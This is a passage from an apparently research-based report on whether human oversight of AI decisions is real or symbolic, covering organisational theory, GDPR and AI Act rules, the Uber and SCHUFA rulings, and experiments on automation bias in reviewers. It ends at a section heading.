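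It is hard to say how often this happens. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) discusses criticisms that his book concentrated on the UK, tended to "sample on the dependent variable", and lacked a theory of the mechanism that keeps auditing going. Sampling on the dependent variable means choosing cases because they show the effect in question. Such cases can illustrate how auditing goes wrong, but they can't show how common the problem is or what distinguishes it from auditing that goes well.

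Power also softened his conclusion in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019). The paper models how auditing sustains itself, and holds that auditing does not inherently undermine value and may add to it. A hospital's log of which version of a tool it used for each patient may seem like routine paperwork, but if someone discovers a fault in the tool, the log is the only way to find the other patients at risk.

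### Vague law and visible compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act banned discrimination at work but did not spell out what employers had to do to comply. Personnel managers and lawyers settled on antidiscrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices, and employers copied one another.

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, in *When organizations rule*, describe how such structures became symbols of compliance, first within organisations and later among judges. They call this "legal endogeneity", because the organisations a law regulates help determine what it means. In 1998, for instance, the US Supreme Court allowed employers to defend themselves against some harassment claims by showing that they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably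 failed to use the procedures provided. A written policy with a complaints procedure became an obvious way to show such care.

In *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) analysed a representative sample of federal judges' opinions from the 35 years after the Act. In some opinions, judges inferred from an employer's structures that it had not discriminated, without meaningfully examining whether the structures worked. Employers were much more likely to win those cases.

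That association fits Edelman's theory, but it does not prove that the judges' reasoning decided the cases. Judges may be more likely to cite an employer's policy when the employee's evidence is weak, and employers with good procedures may discriminate less. Written opinions also leave out the many disputes that settle early. Still, judges can't know which employers deserve credit for having a grievance procedure unless they ask whether it works.

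If the same process is at work in BetterTogether, the hospital's lawyers will design the committee, and it will appear soon after a law requires "appropriate" oversight of AI without defining it. When an injured patient sues, the lawyers will produce the minutes as evidence of care, and if a judge accepts them, other hospitals will copy the format. A judge could also ask what the hospital did about the five objections, in which case the minutes would count against the hospital. Hospitals would then have to take objections more seriously or stop recording them.

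### Following a policy that does not work

An organisation can carry out a policy that doesn't achieve its purpose. Bromley and Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, called this means-ends decoupling. They argued that it was more common and more consequential than policy-practice decoupling, in which an organisation adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out. By 2012 "decoupling" usually meant the policy-practice kind, and they argued that this usage obscured the means-ends kind.

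*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* connects the change to growing demands for accountability and transparency, which press organisations to carry out their stated policies. When it is hard to tell whether a practice serves its goal, an organisation under this pressure may follow and monitor the practice closely without getting nearer to the goal. The paper lists three consequences: internal structures grow more complex, reform never ends, and resources are diverted from the organisation's core goals. At BetterTogether, a committee that failed to reduce injuries might add a subcommittee, later introduce a new template, and later still hire a consultant to review it.

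If BetterTogether's policy says that no tool will launch over the committee's objection, the five launches broke it, and the hospital has a gap between policy and practice. If the policy promises only that the committee will advise the chief executive, the hospital has followed it, and any failure to protect patients is a gap between means and ends. A hospital can therefore close a gap between policy and practice by changing the policy to promise less.

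Giving the committee a veto would close the gap between policy and practice, but the veto would be worth having only if the committee was good at picking out harmful tools. Suppose ten of the 50 tools would harm patients. If the committee chose its five objections for reasons unrelated to harm, such as missing forms, about one of the five would concern a harmful tool. A veto would then block one harmful tool and four harmless ones, and nine harmful tools would still launch. If all five objections concerned harmful tools, a veto would halve the number of harmful tools that reached patients.

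In *Understanding the Implementation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Organizations*, Horneber (2025) applied these ideas to AI by reviewing earlier research on why organisations struggle to put their principles into effect. He concluded that both kinds of decoupling can explain these struggles. He also emphasised the role of AI practitioners, who may act as "institutional entrepreneurs" and push for change, or as "custodians" who preserve existing ways of working. An engineer at BetterTogether who refused to submit a tool until she had tested it on frail patients, though the committee never asked her to test it on them, would be an entrepreneur in this sense. The review shows that the theory fits difficulties other researchers reported, but learning how common each gap is requires measuring it inside firms.

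All four explanations could be true of the same hospital, but under each one an investigator should look for different evidence and a veto would have a different effect.

| Explanation | What an investigator would find | Likely effect of a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy and buffering | The committee resembles those of other hospitals, and nobody tracks the tools after launch | Small, because members would avoid an open clash |
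| Checking the paperwork | Objections follow gaps in the files, and developers spend more time on forms | Tools with incomplete files wait, whether or not they are safe |
| Visible compliance | The committee's design follows whatever courts and regulators accept | Depends on whether courts look at how the hospital uses it |
| Means-ends decoupling | The hospital follows the committee's advice, and patients are no safer | None for patients, unless the committee can recognise harmful tools |

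### What a reviewer does for the organisation

An individual reviewer can serve an organisation in the same ways as a committee. A doctor who spends five minutes on each of DocBot's plans needs about 83 hours to review 1,000 of them, but she could sign them all in 17 minutes at one per second. The signatures look the same either way, so a hospital that only wants to reassure patients has no reason to pay for the 83 hours.

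Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser argue that the gap between apparent and actual human involvement affects more than individual cases, because it also makes automation harder for the public to govern. Voters who believe that officials are deciding welfare claims, for example, have no reason to demand rules for the software.

Organisations can make people believe that an AI system is properly overseen by saying it has a "human in the loop". *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares loose use of this phrase to greenwashing. The phrase suits a remotely operated robot, which sends sensor data to a person and receives instructions back. A decision system usually has no such return path, so the phrase doesn't specify what the person sees, when they can intervene or whether intervening changes anything. Involving a person can also bring a legal advantage, because some rights under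 EU data protection law cover only decisions "based solely on automated processing". The paper quotes the scholar Ben Green's warning that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result".

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how blame can shift in this way. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people who built it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, but a light on their control panel had led them to think an open valve was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the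 signal to close it.

A doctor who signs DocBot's plans could end up in the same position. Her signature reassures patients, but it also makes her someone to blame if there is an accident. Elish's cases show that the wrong person can be blamed, but not that organisations appoint reviewers for that purpose. Showing that would take internal evidence like that obtained by a royal commission into Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme. Having a reviewer to blame also gives the organisation only partial protection. Employers usually have to pay for their employees' negligence, so the hospital may still lose a lawsuit even if it saves its reputation. A doctor who expects to be blamed also has a reason to read the plans, or to state in writing that she doesn't have time to read them.

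### Whether more governance can mean less control

Meyer and Rowan's theory implies that a useless committee leaves daily work much as it was. In *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, Frimpong (2026) proposes that as rules multiply and AI grows more complex, added governance can leave an organisation less able to control its systems. On this hypothesis, responsibility spreads over so many departments that none can decide, and new committees attract attention but have no authority. Control passes to vendors and cloud providers, while the organisation stays accountable. When something goes wrong, layers of approval and fear of liability slow the response.

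This hypothesis is untested. Frimpong sets out six propositions, describes them as exploratory and calls for others to test them across sectors. That will be difficult, because he expects the effect to be strongest in fields such as banking and healthcare, where regulation is heavy but AI is also complex and often comes from outside vendors. Complexity and dependence on vendors could weaken control even without regulation. A fair test might involve measuring how long hospitals take to suspend a faulty tool before and after a new rule, and comparing them with similar hospitals that the rule does not cover. One proposition would need rewording first, because it predicts inversion in organisations that have many formal structures but little concentrated authority, and that combination is also one of its signs of inversion.

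Frimpong's remedy, concentrated authority with a clear power of veto, also seems to conflict with Laux's principle that no single body should hold all the power, but only partly, because stopping a tool and launching one are different decisions. If three departments must agree in turn to suspend DocBot and each takes two days, patients are exposed for six days, compared with at most two if any department can suspend it alone. BetterTogether could let any one of the three suspend a tool but require all three to approve a launch.

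### How a symbol can gain force

A committee set up as a formality may later provide substantive oversight. Meyer and Rowan themselves thought that displays of confidence could have real effects, because people who publicly commit to a structure also work behind the scenes to make things turn out well. They did not consider this fraudulent, and they took no position on whether decoupled organisations are less effective in the long run.

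Later researchers found organisations that began to follow policies that had existed mainly on paper, a process they call recoupling. András Tilcsik studied a government agency in a post-communist country whose officials disliked a new budgeting method. They formally adopted it but went on allocating money as before. To keep up appearances, however, they had to hire people trained in the method, and these recruits believed in it. As the recruits gained influence, they put the method into practice. Tim Hallett observed an American elementary school where a new principal began to enforce accountability rules that had previously made little difference in the classroom. She closed the gap between policy and practice, but the change threw the teachers into turmoil, which suggests that recoupling can be painful and that enforcing a rule does not make it a good one.

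BetterTogether's committee could gain influence in a similar way. A nurse who joins because she cares about frail patients gains a title, a monthly meeting and a right to see the files. Her written objections also make her riskier to ignore, because a patient's lawyer could later use them to show that the hospital knew of the danger. The chief executive may therefore ask her to raise her concerns by telephone, so that there is no written record.

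The closest thing to a direct dispute over whether this happens concerns privacy law. The legal scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers in the United States at companies regarded as leaders in the field. The officers said their job had grown well beyond legal compliance. Regulators had broad and unpredictable powers to punish unfair practices, and new laws forced companies to disclose data breaches, so senior managers had begun to listen to the officers, who understood the risk. This evidence suggests that vague law had strengthened privacy officers, whereas Edelman's theory implies that they would be figureheads.

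Ari Waldman reached a much bleaker conclusion after interviewing lawyers, privacy staff, and the engineers and designers who built the products. The officers' broad idea of privacy seldom reached the engineers, who tended to think of privacy as data security or a matter for the legal department. He later applied Edelman's theory to the field, arguing that companies were passing off checklists, policies and assessments as compliance.

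The two accounts could both be true. Bamberger and Mulligan chose leading companies and spoke to the people with most reason to think the role important. The engineers Waldman interviewed might not have known that a privacy officer had changed a product before it reached them. A company could well have an influential privacy officer and indifferent designers. But interviews can't establish whether the officers' work made customers' data any safer.

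To find out which view fits AI committees, someone would have to follow them for years and record whether hospitals took their advice when it would cost money, since almost any hospital will accept a suggestion to reword a leaflet. Hospitals will keep launching profitable tools over the committees' objections if the committees stay symbolic. They will increasingly delay or redesign such tools if the committees gain force, and fewer patients will be harmed.

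The researcher would have to examine the tools themselves, not just count objections. A powerful committee might rarely object, because developers who feared it would repair or abandon weak tools before submitting them. Suppose a group of hospitals sends its committees only those tools that will affect more than 500 patients a year. She could compare tools just above that threshold with tools just below it. If the tools above it harmed a smaller share of their patients, and the difference grew as the committees got older, that would favour recoupling. If they had better files but did just as much harm, the critics would be right about these hospitals. She would also need to check whether developers had kept tools at, say, 490 patients to avoid review, which would itself suggest that the committees had some power over them.

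## How laws and regulators tell real review from a rubber stamp

Judges and regulators usually have to decide from documents and testimony whether oversight is real, often because someone has complained. They can seldom follow a hospital's committee for years first. The outcome then depends heavily on what the law requires the organisation to prove. Some laws require only that a person took part in the decision. Others require that the person could have changed it, and a few require that the review made people safer.

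### What 41 policies ask for

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other texts that call for such oversight, and sorted them by their central principle.

Twenty of the texts, all passed or proposed laws, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Many follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Fourteen texts stress that officials keep their discretion. Ten of those concern American tools that score the risk posed by defendants or the risk to children. For example, COMPAS predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, and its developer, Northpointe, advised staff to override the score "as appropriate".

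The remaining seven texts call for "meaningful" human input. None defines the term precisely, but together they suggest that a reviewer should be able to disagree with the algorithm's output, understand how the algorithm works, and weigh all the relevant information herself.

These counts describe only the texts Green collected. He found them through searches, academic articles and news stories, and he sought out documents on the American tools because they were controversial.

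Green objects that little evidence supports any of the three approaches. A ban on "solely" automated decisions doesn't apply if a person is even nominally involved, so it can encourage rubber-stamping. Discretion gives officials real power, but in most of the research Green cites, people overrode algorithms in the wrong cases. American judges often detained defendants who were recommended for release based on a risk score, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The extra detentions may partly reflect a judge's view of how much risk is acceptable, which can't be determined from a score, but the racial difference is much harder to defend. On "meaningful" review, Green cites studies in which automation bias persisted after training, and others in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

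Green also objects that oversight policies make bad algorithms look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS risk scores when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use them if they may not change any.

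The court could answer that its finding concerned one sentence, and that a score may properly influence other sentences without dictating them. But that assumes judges know how much a score has influenced them, and Green cites evidence that people often don't.

Oversight policies can also shift blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" detective work. Green thinks the people who chose to use such a system should answer for it, and that some uses of algorithms would be unjustified even with perfect reviewers.

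### Evidence first, then public approval

Green proposes requiring a government agency to justify an algorithm before using it. In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and, if people will work with it, whether there is evidence that they can do so well.

The answer to the first question depends on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police. If a decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, officials should decide without it. If the decision needs little judgement and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm should do most of the work, and too much human involvement could make results worse. In mixed cases, officials should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

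To answer the second question, the agency would run experiments, first with members of the public, because they are cheap to recruit, and then with the staff who would use the system. It would also need a plan to keep monitoring the staff after launch.

In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body must approve it. Green's model is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

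Most of the 41 policies let an agency assume that its reviewers will catch errors. Under Green's proposal, the agency would have to assume that they won't until it has evidence otherwise. Laux's principle of justification is a similar requirement. But a busy council might approve reports that nobody has read closely.

Green's rule also favours existing practice, which may be worse than using the algorithm. Suppose officials currently get 20% of decisions wrong and would get 12% wrong with the algorithm's help. Every 1,000 decisions made while the agency waits for approval then include 80 avoidable errors. The wait may still be justified to keep out algorithms that would have made decisions worse, but it does more harm where officials perform badly now.

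### When a decision is "solely" automated

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented.

Under guidance that the EU's data protection regulators finalised in 2018, Article 22 covers a decision that a clerk approved with one click, even though a literal reading would exclude it. Human involvement must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, as Metikoš notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023). The reviewer must also consider all the relevant data. The UK's Information Commissioner took the same view in 2020, advising that a decision stays within Article 22 if a human has "rubber-stamped" it.

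According to Green, both regulators also warned that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. But the agreement rate is a poor test of review when the system is accurate. If DocBot is wrong in 2% of cases, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 98% of the time, and so will a careless reviewer who overrides 20 out of 1,000 plans at random.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) suggests using such figures more cautiously. It argues that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is in effect making the decisions and supervise it accordingly. This is practical advice, since the EDPS states that its paper offers no legal interpretation.

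In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a loan applicant whom a bank then turned down. It argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. Had the court agreed, applicants could have been left without an explanation of their scores, because the bank could not give one and the agency would not have had to.

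After *SCHUFA*, the test is how much a bank relies on a score in practice, so an employee's formal power to ignore the score is not decisive. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores.

But "strongly" has no numerical threshold, and a high rate of agreement does not prove that loan officers relied on the score. They might have rejected the same people without it because they saw the same debts. A better test would compare applicants with similar finances but different scores. If the bank treated them very differently, its decisions probably depended on the score.

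### The Uber and Ola drivers

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined Uber's claim that employees had reviewed its decisions to close drivers' accounts after concluding that the drivers had committed fraud. Those drivers were among a group from London who had sued Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, with the backing of the App Drivers and Couriers Union. A lower court had accepted Uber's claim.

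The appeal court, however, found the reviews "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", according to the barrister Jacob Turner, writing for Fountain Court Chambers (2023). Turner had advised the drivers' lawyer, but Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* describes the finding the same way.

The drivers needed that finding because they wanted to know why Uber had dismissed them. Metikoš explains that the court limited the GDPR's right to information about an algorithm's logic to decisions that are solely automated. The drivers therefore had to show that the human review was only a formality before they could learn how the software had judged them. But Uber held most of the evidence about the review, since drivers can't see what happens inside a risk team. This test can work only if the company has to back up its account of the review.

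Once the court had found the review symbolic, Uber had to disclose the factors behind the decisions and their approximate weight. The companies objected that this would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters, but the court held that these concerns did not justify withholding everything. Uber still did not fully comply, and in October 2023 a district court found that it owed penalties in the cases of two drivers. The union ADCU put the penalties at €584,000 in *Uber ordered to pay €584 000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

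Metikoš criticises the limit the court placed on the right to an explanation. When a human makes the final decision but an algorithm plays a crucial part, the person affected may want an explanation just as much. Austria's data protection authority granted an explanation in such a case in 2020.

A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software had suspended drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or low ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," said the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as quoted in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The authority also found that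 Uber had not properly told drivers about the automated decisions.

France's regulator, the CNIL, worked on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding behind the fine to a "complete absence of human intervention." The fine was therefore not a penalty for rubber-stamping, and the authority did not have to decide how much review is enough. Uber has appealed, and there is no final judgment yet, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber says that people now take part in these decisions, as Hennis reports in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (2026). If drivers dispute that, a court will have to return to the harder question from 2023.

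Article 22 restricts how decisions are made, so neither case depended on how many deactivations were mistaken. Uber could have broken the law even if it was right about every driver, and a company that complied could still dismiss many innocent drivers.

### Newer definitions in Britain and California

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D in February 2026, and California has adopted regulations whose duties for automated decisions begin in January 2027. Both put into law the distinction between real review and a rubber stamp, which the EU left to guidance.

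| Law | What counts as real involvement | What follows if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with regulators' guidance | A person with the authority and competence to change the decision considers all the relevant data | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | "Meaningful human involvement", which depends partly on how far the decision rests on profiling (automated assessment of a person's characteristics) | The organisation must inform the person, hear her objections, offer human intervention and let her contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records |
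| California's privacy regulations | A person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision | The business must give notice, explain its use of the technology on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out |

In the EU, a company that admits its review is a formality may have to stop making the decisions, so it has a strong reason to insist that the review is real. A British company that handles no sensitive data can often admit that software decides and provide the safeguards instead. People then at least know that software made the decision. But nobody looks at their case unless they object, and Cigna's estimate suggests that few will. The British law also lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so the definition may change.

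California's test for real review is the easiest to check. An investigator can ask for training records, see whether the reviewer opened anything besides the system's output, and find out who has the authority to change a decision. These checks would expose batch signing of the kind reported at Cigna.

They would not identify a careful reviewer with poor judgement. Suppose the weaker reviewer from the earlier calculations is trained, reads every patient's file and is allowed to change any plan. Her involvement would probably count as real under all three laws, even when she adds more errors than she removes.

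### Approving decisions and monitoring systems

The EU's AI Act sets a more ambitious aim for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, reverse the system's outputs and stop it. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition from a distance, two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

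Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The two articles depend on each other, because an override button built by the provider doesn't help if a hospital gives its doctors no time to use it. The EU had planned to apply these duties from August 2026 but postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

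The EDPS defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement by someone with the power and position to monitor the system in substance. "Effective" oversight has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or making decisions fairer. The definitions overlap, since the EDPS also expects meaningful involvement to improve decisions. The difference matters most for evidence. An investigator can learn a good deal about a reviewer's power and activity by watching her work, but must examine what happened to the people affected by the decisions to learn what effect she had.

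Even the power to override a system is hard to judge from documents. The EDPS describes a Polish algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers at the employment offices could officially override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

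Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that Article 14 may protect people better than the human step that Article 22 seems to demand. They compare a person who must approve a decision to a gate, because nothing happens until she acts. An overseer who monitors a system is more like a switch, because the system runs without her but she can interrupt it. A doctor who must click "approve" on every plan is a gate even if she reads none of them, so her approval doesn't show that she reviewed the plan. Article 14 requires an overseer who is prepared and able to intervene.

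Monitoring can also make better use of a doctor's time. If she has 50 hours to review 1,000 plans, she can spend three minutes on each. If she instead monitors the system and examines 100 suspicious plans, she can spend half an hour on each. Whether patients benefit depends on how many of the bad plans are among the 100.

There are two reasons to doubt the argument. Requiring a doctor's approval before treatment is safer in one respect, because a doctor who falls asleep approves nothing, while an unwatched system keeps treating patients. Baum and Laux also compare the bare wording of Article 22 with the stated goal of Article 14. Regulators already interpret Article 22 as requiring "meaningful" human involvement, and a hospital could satisfy Article 14 on paper with a dashboard that nobody watches.

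A hospital that switched from approving DocBot's plans to monitoring them might also need one of the exceptions in Article 22, because plans that take effect without approval may be solely automated decisions. The hospital could use both approval and monitoring, but Baum and Laux warn that a doctor who has just approved a plan is badly placed to check it. They suggest having someone else look for patterns across cases and having the software flag where the doctor's judgements differ from an independent benchmark.

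### Testing a whole organisation

None of these rules covers committees in much detail, but two American tests do. Both come from fields where officials have long dealt with controls that exist only on paper.

Banks use statistical models to set prices and estimate losses. In guidance from 2011, American bank supervisors told them to subject these models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. They said this depends on incentives, competence and influence. These closely resemble Sterz and colleagues' conditions for an individual overseer, but they apply to a department, and influence includes having enough standing that managers act on the criticism. The supervisors' revised guidance, issued in April 2026, does not cover generative AI or AI agents.

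The US Justice Department uses a broader test when deciding how to treat a company that has broken the law. Prosecutors ask whether the company's compliance programme is well designed, whether it is applied in good faith with enough resources and power, and whether it works in practice. Since 2024 the department's guidance has also covered AI, and prosecutors may ask what baseline of human decision-making a company uses to assess AI.

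BetterTogether's ethics committee objected to five of 50 tools, and the hospital launched all 50 anyway. The committee's members may be competent and independent, but the launches suggest that they have no influence, so the committee would probably fail the bank supervisors' test. It would also do badly on the Justice Department's second question. Giving the committee a veto would fix both problems but would not settle the department's third question, which tests for means-ends decoupling.

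Prosecutors have a skewed view, however, because they examine companies after misconduct and seldom see programmes that prevented it. The department accepts that a violation does not by itself prove that a programme was ineffective, since no programme prevents every violation. Judging a committee fairly would require knowing how often harmful tools reached patients at similar hospitals that had no committee.

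### Checklists and planted errors

An auditor certifying a hospital's compliance with Article 14 needs criteria she can check. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) expect compliance tests to range from simple checklists to experiments.

A checklist turns the law into questions, such as whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias. It is cheap, and any trained auditor can use it. But a doctor can hear a lecture on automation bias in the morning and accept a bad plan from the AI that afternoon. The list could also keep growing, with items on the length of shifts, the content of the training and the skills of each overseer. Langer and colleagues warn that if the standards stay vague, almost any arrangement could pass, and an organisation could argue afterwards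 that whatever it did was the best possible option.

The alternative is to test the overseers. Researchers would count how often overseers noticed bad outputs and correctly overrode them during a set period of monitoring. Airports already do something similar during ordinary work. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught or missed them. A hospital could insert invented patients into DocBot's queue, as long as it removed them before anyone ordered the drugs.

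Such a test measures the catch rate directly, but small tests are imprecise. If a doctor catches 16 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The false-override rate can be even harder to estimate. Suppose DocBot is wrong in 2% of cases and the doctor's true catch rate is 80%. She then improves results only if she overrides fewer than about 1.6% of the correct plans. To establish that with 95% confidence, she would have to review more than 180 correct plans without overriding any of them. A hospital might manage this by pooling results from several doctors, but it would then learn about the group rather than any individual doctor.

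Testing is also expensive, and small firms could struggle to pay for it. It takes people who know how to run experiments, and results from one ward may not apply to another. Langer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests, for example after a software update or a change of staff. They suggest that an auditor might start with a checklist and run experiments if the checklist results are unclear.

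That sequence would miss the weaker reviewer because she would clearly pass the checklist, with her training, her authority and a working stop button. It would be safer, at least where mistakes can seriously hurt people, to reject any arrangement that fails the checklist and go on to test any that passes.

Tests also miss some errors. Researchers can plant only errors they have thought of, and only where they know the right answer. In hiring, people disagree about what a fair decision is, and several definitions of fairness can't all be satisfied at once. A doctor might catch every planted overdose but never notice that DocBot slightly undertreats older women, because each plan looks reasonable. To find that kind of error, the hospital would have to follow up a sample of real patients from each group, and by then some of them would already have had the wrong treatment.

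## Experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

Researchers have shown doctors, recruiters, bankers and online volunteers recommendations from AI systems, some of them wrong, and recorded which ones they accepted. The most useful experiments also measure how well the AI and the people perform separately, which shows whether review improved on the AI alone.

### Early experiments and two meta-analyses

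Before Green reviewed oversight policies, he and Chen asked online workers to make predictions about defendants with the help of a risk score (*Disparate Interactions*, 2019). The workers used the score differently depending on the defendant's race. If the defendant was Black, they were 36.4% more likely to predict a higher risk than the score did, and 21.5% less likely to predict a lower one.

A second paper from the same year, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, added lending decisions. According to *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, NeurIPS's summary of a conference talk on this work, seeing a score also made participants more averse to risk. Scores are meant to help people estimate how risky a defendant or borrower is. Here they also seem to have changed how much risk participants would accept, which could lead to extra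 detentions even if every score is accurate. The participants were online workers rather than judges, but the racial pattern resembles the one Green later described in American courts.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

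One of the pooled experiments suggests why. People recruited from the same population did several tasks with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave. At identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so the combination did better than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

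The same pattern held across the experiments. People and AI together outperformed either alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better. These results support Bainbridge's warning about asking people to monitor a machine that does the job better than they do.

The type of task mattered too. People and AI together showed a loss in performance on tasks that involved choosing among set options, and an apparent gain on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, though that gain was small enough to be due to chance. Approving a loan or a diagnosis is a task of the first type. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

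Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. The agents included 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the first analysis, and the result was much the same. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons because few researchers had tested the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

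Performance in these papers includes speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, so the averages are only a rough guide to oversight. To find out which errors reviewers miss, researchers need experiments in which they know exactly when the AI was wrong.

### When some of the advice is wrong

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Dratsch and colleagues, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives its results in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had prepared themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

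When the AI's suggestion was correct, about 80% of the radiologists' ratings were correct. When it was wrong, the share fell to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and 45.5% among the most experienced.

| Readers' experience | Wrong suggestions corrected | Correct suggestions overridden | Error rate after review (30% without it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.8% | 20.3% | 38% |
| Moderate | 24.8% | 18.7% | 36% |
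| High | 45.5% | 17.7% | 29% |

Readers may have caught somewhat more errors than the first column indicates, because a reader who rejected a wrong rating might have chosen another wrong one. The inexperienced readers were about as likely to override a correct suggestion as to fix a wrong one, so their review was little better than random and added errors. Only the most experienced readers improved on the suggestions, by about one mammogram in 100.

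Doctors might be more careful if they could choose whether to consult the AI and had learned about its weaknesses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that tested this in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases.

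Blinded assessors scored the physicians' reasoning. Physicians who had received flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower, after statistical adjustment. They also put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, physicians given flawed advice got about 62% of those cases right. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Some physicians may therefore never have seen the errors, so the 62% doesn't measure how often they caught them.

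Because the trial compared flawed advice with good advice, it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites an experiment with 223 health professionals that did compare flawed advice with none. Correct AI advice made the professionals far more likely to decide correctly, but incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

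### When the system stops working

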